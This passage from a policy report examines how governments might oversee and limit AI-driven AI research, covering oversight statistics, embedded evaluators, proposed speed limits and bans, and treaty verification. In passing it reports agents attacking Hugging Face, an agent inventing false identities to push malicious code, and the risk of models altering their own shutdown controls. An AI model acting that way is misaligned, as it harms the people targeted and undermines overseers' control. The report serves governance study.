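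A company could still influence the result. It could raise the automated share by splitting easy tasks into many entries, or lower it by leaving them combined. It could also count a quick human approval as supervision and so avoid reporting any fully autonomous work.

Anthropic's published figures on oversight leave out a lot. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor blocked over 20,000 of the more than a billion decisions agents made that month, or about one in 47,000. The low rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed a lot. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, but people see only about 50 of them.

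Anthropic also reported that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing in one week of July. An outsider cannot tell whether that week was typical or what the company counted as safety work. To check, an auditor would need the underlying records and a sample of tasks to rate independently.

### Reports on internal use

California, New York and Illinois will receive summaries of developers' own assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A fuller report would list the unreleased models that do research, the number of agents, what the agents may do without approval, and how much they have sped up progress. Such a report would address the danger of runaway self-improvement more directly than any requirement tied to a product's release.

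Anthropic's August report shows how a company can give officials the wrong impression without stating anything false. A regulator who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would not have guessed that the central estimate was almost 2. A report on the models of mid-July also could not cover one that finished training in September, even though the later model might be doing much more of the research.

Regulators could reduce both problems by requiring companies to give the central estimate with its range, and to report again whenever a new internal model starts doing research. They should also receive the same version of the report that the outside evaluator reads. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for a congressional committee to deal with automated AI research. The committee could question companies about their reports, though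 its members would need technical staff to understand the answers.

### Notice of large training runs

President Biden's order, since revoked, required developers to tell the government about very large training runs. Advance notice gives officials time to prepare tests and ask about security before the model exists. They could check a company's notice against its chip purchases and electricity use, although neither would show what the chips were computing.

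Notifying a regulator would also create a dated record of a company's plans. Anthropic announced in November that it had delayed its next large training run from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or could verify the new one. A confidential filing made before the change would have let a regulator confirm the original date.

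However, METR was confident that the acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training computation, so this measure would probably have missed it. A company can find better algorithms through many experiments that are each too small to reach a reporting threshold. It could also divide a large project into separate runs or improve an existing model instead of training a new one. Regulators would therefore need to know the total computation used for research as well as the size of the largest run.

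### Protected disclosures

Employees may notice a change before it appears in any official figure. A researcher might see that colleagues have stopped reading the code the AI writes, or that managers have shortened a safety review to meet a deadline. California and Illinois give special protection only to safety staff who report such things.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. A public resignation draws attention, but someone who leaves can't see what the company does next. An employee with a secure channel to a government body that has technical staff could pass on details without publishing them or resigning.

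A company can limit what any one employee knows by restricting access to its newest models and test results. Staff may also keep quiet because they own shares in the company or fear being identified in a small team. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will have first-hand knowledge to disclose. Officials should therefore treat the absence of complaints as weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

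### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic committed to using such evaluators in September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Ghaffary reported that Anthropic plans to bring in several organisations and give them that level of access to its internal processes, systems and data. The evaluators are meant to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor important measurements.

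Neither company appears to have published findings from an embedded evaluator by early December. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic come closest, but Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that work was separate from the pledge, in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. On 30 November Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" compulsory, according to Common Dreams.

METR's experience supports the idea. Internal data and about 15 interviews allowed it to correct the impression that public models gave and to challenge a conclusion in the company's own risk report. It changed its mind about the bottlenecks as it received more detailed information, so a visitor who left after a week might have reported one of the earlier views.

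But Anthropic limited METR's access to its systems and unreleased models, and redacted much of the report. METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The public therefore knows that most of the key evidence is missing, but has to trust METR's judgement about what that evidence showed.

An embedded evaluator could face the same limits for longer. The company could choose a sympathetic organisation, keep it away from a sensitive project or end the arrangement after a critical finding. Evaluators who work beside staff every day may also come to share their assumptions. Common Dreams quotes Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project as warning that under Amodei's wider proposal companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

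These problems would be smaller if a public body chose the evaluators, received their unredacted findings and had to approve the removal of any evaluator. The evaluators would also need access to the computing records to find projects that nobody had told them about. Under the voluntary pledges, a government sees only what the company and its evaluators choose to share.

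## Proposed limits on recursive self-improvement

The mildest American proposals to slow the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have a company wait a few weeks before using a new model in its own research. The strictest would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. None of the proposals was law in early December 2026.

If officials do nothing, a company subject to a fixed wait can go ahead when the wait ends, while a company that needs approval is held back until somebody grants it.

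| Proposal | Trigger | Who enforces it | What ends it | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safety case before training continues | A frontier training run | A reviewer that a law would have to name | An adequate safety case | Company's policy position |
| Anthropic's own wait | A new frontier model | Anthropic | 14 days | Voluntary |
| Amodei: legal wait | A frontier model with much greater abilities | A government agency | 60 to 90 days, unless the agency extends it | Outline |
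| Amodei: capability thresholds | A model that passes a threshold without matching safeguards | A regulator | Adequate safeguards | Outline |
| Khanna: Human Control Over AI Act | A model that improves itself or changes its own goals or controls | A new agency | Federal safeguards and the agency's approval | Announced |
| Sanders and Casar: pause | A system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | A new department | A fully staffed department and safety rules | In committee |
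| Sanders and Casar: ban | Superintelligence, or a system with certain warning traits | The same department | Nothing | In committee |

### Preparing to slow down

The mildest request came from employees of the AI companies, whose open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked for preparations that would let developers slow down if they ever needed to. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the letter set off a debate about when slowing down would be prudent and whether to prepare for it at all. People became more alarmed when they learned, only after the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI had spent months training models with access to a shared message board.

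The letter is not binding, but preparation is still useful because a government that decided tomorrow to slow AI research would have no agreed way to measure how fast that research is moving and no inspectors who know where to look.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to prepare by setting up a joint select committee on automated AI research, with members from both chambers. It calls the threat "significant and time-sensitive enough for Congress to act decisively". One argument for the idea is that no existing committee has sole responsibility for the subject. The Senate version of the Sanders and Casar bill went to the commerce committee and the House version to the oversight committee. A joint committee could hear the evidence once, though it might still have to let other committees write the law.

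### A safety case before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI said developers should have to produce a safety case before frontier training runs continue. Safety cases usually concern a finished model, which testers can examine. Before the model is finished, the company has to base its case on earlier models, the size of the run and its own precautions, such as limits on who can access the weights and what the model can connect to during training.

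Such a rule could work in stages. Suppose a company argues that its safeguards are adequate for a model that can work alone on tasks of up to a week. Halfway through training, it tests a saved copy and finds that the copy can complete two-week tasks. The company's argument no longer covers the model, so training stops until the company makes a better argument.

Requiring a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the most about the model, but the rule's effect depends on how strict the reviewer is. A strict reviewer who shared the AI Security Institute directors' doubts about current safety techniques might have to reject every safety case for a much more capable system, which would turn the rule into a pause. A lenient one could accept a well-written document with little evidence behind it.

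### Amodei's outline of 30 November

In September, Dario Amodei argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He believed AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents what he calls an early outline of legislation, with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and a rule that ties progress to safeguards.

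The state laws already require risk assessments when a large developer releases a model. Amodei would require one before the developer trains a new frontier model or uses it internally. According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column, companies would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly, but could show sensitive material to evaluators or regulators without publishing it.

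Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test models for biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks. They would also try to breach developers' defences to see whether a thief could steal model weights or research secrets. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could use a set administrative process to block training and internal use as well as release. A regulator could also stop the training or use of any model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

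This goes well beyond the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, under which the government would have to convince a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. Amodei now also wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and would not let a company escape a lawsuit just because it had complied with that law.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for them. He points out that the October draft is the only federal bill the company has supported. Common Dreams quotes him suggesting a test in which someone writes the strong bill the essay describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports it.

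Companies may also satisfy the letter of the rules without serving their purpose. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that it would be hard to specify a risk report that a determined company could not game, and notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's law alongside its own safety policy. Government power to block a model would help, because a company would then have something to lose by submitting a weak report.

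### What a wait of 60 to 90 days buys

Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period during which nobody could use a much more capable new model to improve the abilities of future frontier models. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

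If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 8% in 14 days, 40% in 60 days and 70% in 90 days. On that trend, if the most capable AI could complete ten-hour tasks when a 60- or 90-day wait began, it would reach about 14 or 17 hours, respectively, by the end.

These figures describe how far AI advances at the present pace during a wait. They overstate the delay, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose the new model would let a company do research 1.2 times as fast as the old one. In a 60-day wait, the staff do work with the old model that would have taken 50 days with the new one, so the wait delays them by ten days. If the new model would double their speed, the wait delays them by 30 days. The rule therefore delays research most after a big jump in ability, when people have the most to check.

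The delays add up over several generations of models. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the rule in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, which studies how fast AI might progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but 126 days is only about a third of a year. The forecast rests on uncertain assumptions, so the exact number is not very reliable. The reason for the small effect is more certain: the model already in use is only slightly worse than the one on hold.

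Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, considers the proposed waits too short and says nothing in the outline would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, Common Dreams reports. An agency could address his concern by using its power to extend the wait, if it had the staff to judge when an extension was needed and the independence to resist the company's objections.

The time would still be useful to testers. Sixty days, twice the maximum in President Trump's voluntary order, is long enough to attack a model's safeguards, run it through simulated networks and repeat the tests after repairs. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, so a similar one would fit into 90 days but not 60. A laboratory trial with novices would not fit into either, since Active Site's took more than a year. These estimates assume that testers receive the model on the first day.

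The company could also use the time. Because the wait applies to capabilities work, staff could presumably use the new model to find security holes or test safeguards while their colleagues used the old one. That would shift the balance of research toward security and safeguards, which may matter more than the delay itself. Anthropic postponed its next training run by at least six weeks, and The Straits Times reports that this helped it move people to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, though the number alone doesn't show how many were serious.

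Other companies could catch up during a wait. Anthropic's voluntary wait doesn't bind its competitors, so one that finished an equally good model on the same day could start using it two weeks earlier. A law would make all American developers wait, but foreign ones could continue. If the 126-day estimate were right and Chinese developers did not slow down, the rule would use up between a third and two-thirds of the six-to-twelve-month lead that Amodei estimates.

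### Khanna's ban until safeguards exist

Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would forbid models that recursively improve themselves. It would also forbid models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity, according to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026).

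The agency would license both the training and deployment of frontier models. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and, unlike evaluators under the voluntary pledges, report directly to the agency. Employees who disabled safeguards, logs or shutdown switches could face criminal penalties, as could anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system.

Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on. If they refused coverage, they would in effect decide which models reached the market.

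Khanna says he based the bill on conversations with safety organisations, including METR, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research, rather than on what AI executives wanted. At the end of September he had shared only a summary, and there is no clear sign that he has introduced the bill since.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day.

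The bill would first pause work on advanced AI, which the House version generally defines as any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that figure every year. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not yet on the market, until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Afterwards, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

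The threshold for the pause is low. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the threshold, though OpenAI has never published the figure. The pause would therefore apply to models of a size that people have used for more than three years. The bill would halt work at the same threshold where the EU imposes extra duties. Taken literally, the ban on modification would also stop a company from retraining a model to repair a faulty safeguard, so the bill needs an exception for repairs if it doesn't already have one.

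The government controls when the pause ends. CAISI has struggled to hire a few dozen specialists, and a whole department would need many more. A president who disliked the pause could end it early by filling the posts quickly and issuing weak rules. One who liked it could prolong it for years by leaving a few posts empty. Setting a fixed date by which Congress had to renew the pause or let it lapse would limit how long a president could prolong it, but wouldn't stop a president from ending it early.

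Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and restrict systems that could help create it. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Staff at several AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was speaking for himself, according to Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

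Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project give the main argument for a rule this broad. They expect case-by-case regulation to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. A general halt would not require that judgement. But the argument also counts against the second half of the bill, which would require the department to judge individual models as soon as the pause ended.

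### When AI counts as improving itself

In an interview reported in IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, Khanna says he wants to ban "AI that can train itself" without human beings, which he says does not exist yet. Under that definition, the ban would have no effect at present. A company could also avoid it indefinitely by having a person approve each step, even if that person understood little.

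A broad definition would cover too much. A ban on using AI to build AI would outlaw the way these companies already work, and would even cover the spelling checker in a programmer's editor. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, and a typical engineer there produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

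Amodei's wait largely avoids the problem, because it restricts a particular model for a particular time and does not depend on whether the loop is complete. It still requires a line between capabilities research and everything else, which is hard to draw when, for example, a better method for detecting errors in training makes a model both safer and more capable. A practical alternative is to restrict the new model's access instead of the purpose of the work, by keeping it away from the computers and code that the company uses for training. This would block some useful safety work, but an embedded evaluator could verify compliance by checking the access records.

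The wait also applies only to a model that is much more capable than its predecessors, so a company could try to avoid it by advancing in small steps. Four successive improvements of 9% compound to a gain of about 41%, equal to two months of progress at the current trend, yet each might seem too small to require a wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing every new model with the last one that completed a wait.

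### Recognising superintelligence

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have changed which AI systems their ban would cover. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The House bill covers AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, so it would not cover a system that only equalled people.

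Neither version specifies which people an AI must outperform. Recent models beat leading virologists on written questions about failed experiments but are still much worse than good researchers at choosing what to study. A test would need a list of fields, a human standard in each and tasks hard enough to measure the best models. The AI Security Institute has already run out of such tasks in hacking. The bill's alternative definition, AI that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, is no easier to apply, since nobody can safely test for it.

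Casar proposes also banning systems that show warning signs. Roll Call lists three of these "precursor characteristics": the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. The first is relevant to bioterrorism and the third to self-improvement. Testers can look for all three before superintelligence exists.

But models on sale today may already have all three traits. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as able to help people make known biological weapons. In July, an agent running on Mythos 5 invented false identities to persuade a stranger to accept malicious code. Many agents can edit the software that runs them. Casar says he does not want to stop all AI and hopes it will lead to medical breakthroughs, but the ban could cover much of the current market unless the department set a minimum level for each trait. The department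 could start from the levels developers already set for biological weapons in their own safety policies.

### Smaller training runs

A compute threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it, and better methods make this easier every year. Training efficiency has doubled about every nine months since 2019. If that rate also held for large models, efficiency rose about 32-fold in the 45 months after GPT-4's release. A run just under 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2026 would then achieve what took more than 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in March 2023, about fifteen times the computation used to train GPT-4.

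The Sanders and Casar trigger would therefore halt work on some old and fairly weak models and miss some newer, stronger ones. It would also miss Evo 2, the largest biological AI model of early 2025, though the ban on systems that help design weapons might cover it. The annual adjustment could lower the threshold, but each reduction would subject more universities and small companies that pose no danger to the rule.

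Rules based on what a model can do, such as Amodei's and Khanna's, are harder to evade in this way, but a regulator learns what a model can do only after somebody has trained it. A law could use a compute threshold to decide who has to notify the government and capability tests to decide who has to stop. It would also have to count all the computation a company uses for research, not just its largest run.

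### Rivals abroad

Casar acknowledges that some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Amodei also rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. A long pause could erase any American lead.

Sanders and Casar reply that their bill would make the State Department seek agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere. The pause would begin before anyone knew whether other countries would sign or comply. Supporters can fairly say that the United States would negotiate more credibly if it had accepted limits itself. But its negotiators would then have less to offer in return for Chinese limits.

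The objection about competition with China is much weaker against a short wait. Amodei argues that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the government can restrain China by other means, and he supports three bills on chip controls. The blogger thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei believes. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If Amodei would still refuse, competition with China is not his decisive reason.

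### Who benefits from going slower

Anthropic would help write the rules for a race it is leading. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Hot Air goes further, alleging that the organisations most likely to become official evaluators have such close financial and personal ties to Anthropic that the company would control its competitors.

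Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Suspicion about the evaluators is a good reason for a public body to choose them and publish their connections, as a licensing system could require. Having no evaluators is harder to justify, because the companies would then judge themselves.

The proposals would affect competition differently. A wait would most hurt the company with the best new model, which in late 2026 could well be Anthropic, and would not hurt a start-up that has no frontier model. Safety cases and risk assessments need a large staff, so they are harder for a newcomer that has just crossed the threshold. The Sanders and Casar pause could help established companies most. It would keep unreleased systems off the market but apparently leave existing ones on sale, so OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could keep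 earning money from their current models while a challenger could not finish its first. That might be acceptable for six months, but a pause of several years would shield the established companies from new competitors.

### The White House and the next Congress

President Trump opposes all of these limits. He told the United Nations General Assembly in September that he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. His June order rules out compulsory licences for new models, which both Khanna and the Sanders and Casar bill would require. He could also veto any bill that made Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait compulsory.

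Neither S. 5493 nor H.R. 10538 appears to have left its committee by early December. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Standard reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original co-sponsor of the House bill, wants Democrats to put a pause, regulation and a ban at the top of their agenda on the first day of the new Congress. Democrats will control both chambers but will lack the votes to pass most bills in the Senate on their own or to override a veto.

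Even some natural allies of Sanders and Casar want less. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". A waiting period would be the easiest of these limits to add to an existing bill. The FRONTIER Act already covers internal use and provides for licensed evaluators, so its sponsors would need to add only the length of the wait, the models it applies to and a penalty for using a model before the wait ends.

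## Agreements between countries and how to check them

National limits on AI can fail because of what happens abroad. An epidemic that starts where nobody screens DNA orders will still reach countries that screen them, and a country that slows its AI research alone may be overtaken. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The paper comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

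No government wants terrorists to have a pathogen, and each benefits from its own controls even if others do nothing. Governments can therefore achieve a good deal against bioterrorism by agreeing to share warnings and adopt common standards. With self-improving AI, each government would most like its rival to stop while continuing its own research, so each side of an agreement to slow AI research needs proof that the other has slowed down.

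### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September during trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a separate channel for defusing serious incidents.

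The White House gave no start date for the channel. It also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. He says each government would first need to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

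The United States has only part of such a system, because its October order to report incidents cited no law. An alert also cannot go out until the company understands what has happened, and OpenAI reached that point nine days after its agents began attacking Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects the channel to cover incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A channel limited to such incidents would leave out runaway self-improvement.

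On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

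AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent went further the next day, saying the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The new understanding extends one from 2024, when Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

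Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of what they would cover or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. It is unclear whether the incident channel has opened.

Nearly all of this is information sharing. The military understanding is the only commitment to limit anything, but it is oral and has little to do with bioterrorism or self-improvement. By early December, neither government had publicly promised the other that it would train smaller models, slow automated research or screen DNA orders.

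Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most that the United States and China can agree on. China is close enough behind the United States to think it can catch up. Washington limits Chinese AI without Beijing's consent by restricting China's access to chips. It tightened those rules on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, to cover advanced chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

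### The United Nations and a shared account of the evidence

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel summarises research for governments to discuss at the Dialogue. Neither can oblige a country to do anything, and both exclude military uses. Trump's opposition to global rules makes agreement on binding limits unlikely.

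The UN Security Council can bind every member state, and has done so on bioterrorism. Resolution 1540, from 2004, requires all countries to have laws that stop terrorists from acquiring biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and to control related materials. A government could cite it as a reason to make DNA screening compulsory. But the resolution leaves the details to each country and does not provide for inspectors. The United States or China could also veto a similar resolution on AI.

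The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of the review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, came out in February. About 30 governments, including China's, nominated experts to advise on it. It describes what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work, but makes no policy recommendations. It gives negotiators a common starting point, which helps when one side might otherwise dismiss a danger as the other's propaganda. But it came out nine months before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so it could not include the best outside evidence on AI-driven research.

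### Checking a limit on training

Suppose the United States and China agreed to ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and inspectors wanted to know how large an operation to look for. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in practice, a run of that size needs 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. Finishing it in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, would take about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as 38,000 average American homes. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the chips alone would cost about $1 billion.

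An operation of that size is hard to hide. Checking would start with each country declaring its large data centres, the number and type of chips in each, and their owners. The other country would then compare the declaration with independent evidence. Satellites can photograph a new building, its electrical substation and its cooling equipment, and infrared images can show waste heat. Electricity records show whether a supposed warehouse uses as much power as a town. Sales records show whether a chipmaker shipped more chips than its customers declared. Scher and colleagues would also use intelligence gathering and whistleblowers.

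Supply records are useful because only a few companies can make advanced chips. The records will become less useful to American inspectors as China makes more of its own chips, because China would then hold the records. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, but a treaty might have to last for decades.

Inspectors would next visit declared sites to count the chips and match serial numbers. They would also need the right to visit undeclared sites at short notice, because a government that cheats would probably do so at a site it hasn't declared.

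Inspectors cannot tell what chips are computing just by counting them. A declared data centre with 100,000 chips could complete the forbidden training run in 29 days while its owner claimed it was answering customers' questions. Scher and colleagues therefore propose first checking whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. At first, inspectors would need ongoing physical access to do this. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of the checking.

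One way to check a declared training run is to have the operator save copies of the model at intervals, together with the code and data. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the computation and sees whether it produces the next saved copy. If 5% of the intervals were falsified, checking 50 of them would expose at least one about 92% of the time. But the inspector would have to handle the operator's most valuable secrets, on a computer that both governments trusted. The method also can't detect runs that the operator hasn't declared.

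Smaller runs are much harder to find, as the following figures show for the same chip and a 90-day run.

| Size of run | Where the figure comes from | Chips | Power | American homes using as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | State laws in California, New York and Illinois | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | 38,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | 3,800 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban in the MIRI proposal | 320 | 450 kilowatts | 380 |
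| 10²² FLOP | Monitoring in the MIRI proposal | 3 | 4.5 kilowatts | 4 |

A satellite would have little chance of spotting 320 chips in an ordinary office building. A company could also spread its research over hundreds of runs of that size, each within the limit.

Better algorithms leave no physical trace. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in three years a developer could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP run with about 1,200 chips and 1.7 megawatts. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven on its own, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

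Any agreement on self-improvement would have a serious weakness if inspectors looked only for large training runs. Such inspectors would probably have missed the acceleration at Anthropic, because the AI agents that do research run on the same chips as those that serve customers, and the two kinds of work look the same from outside.

### A treaty to cap training

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) predates the MIRI proposal. It drafted a ban on developing AI above an agreed amount of computation, which a new international agency would enforce. Scher and colleagues go into more detail about how governments would detect cheating.

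Under the proposed agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models. The limit is one hundredth of the American states' reporting threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would have covered it.

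Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take almost five years to reach the banned level but only 18 days to reach the monitored one. The chip limit therefore works well against a large secret run, but somebody with a small unmonitored cluster could easily carry out runs that require approval without getting it.

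To limit progress in algorithms, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Governments would monitor it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done banned research.

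The agreement would also affect biology, since the genome model Evo 2 is above the banned level. Scher and colleagues want exceptions for safe, specialised AI, but they do not settle which biological models would count as safe. A model that predicts what viruses do could help both vaccine developers and attackers.

The most obvious objection is that neither Washington nor Beijing would sign. Scher and colleagues at MIRI accept that the political will does not exist and that the United States would give up its lead. They reply that leaders would act if they understood the danger, since even a 10% chance of human extinction would be intolerable in any other field. They also propose starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding restrictions later. The incident channel could count as a first stage. But their reply depends on leaders coming to share their view of the danger, and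 Bessent, at least, does not share it.

A second objection is that a government able to track chips and question researchers could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the world. This answer won't persuade people who doubt that superintelligence is likely fairly soon, because they would be accepting a good deal of surveillance for little benefit.

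The 2025 plan is also weaker now than when it was written. It called for a halt before AI could substantially automate AI research, and warned that after that point governments would have to control the running of models as well as their training. Claude already leads some of Anthropic's research, so a treaty signed now might need inspections of how companies use the models they already have. Those inspections would be more intrusive than anything in the plan.

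### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, propose a way for rivals to restrain each other without a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither nuclear power would attack because the other could destroy it in return.

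If one state races to build superintelligence, it may lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate other states. Both possibilities give its rivals good reason to stop it. They could use spies to find the project, then covertly degrade its training runs, openly attack its computers or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. A state that expects this response has less reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in this position, because data centres are easy to sabotage.

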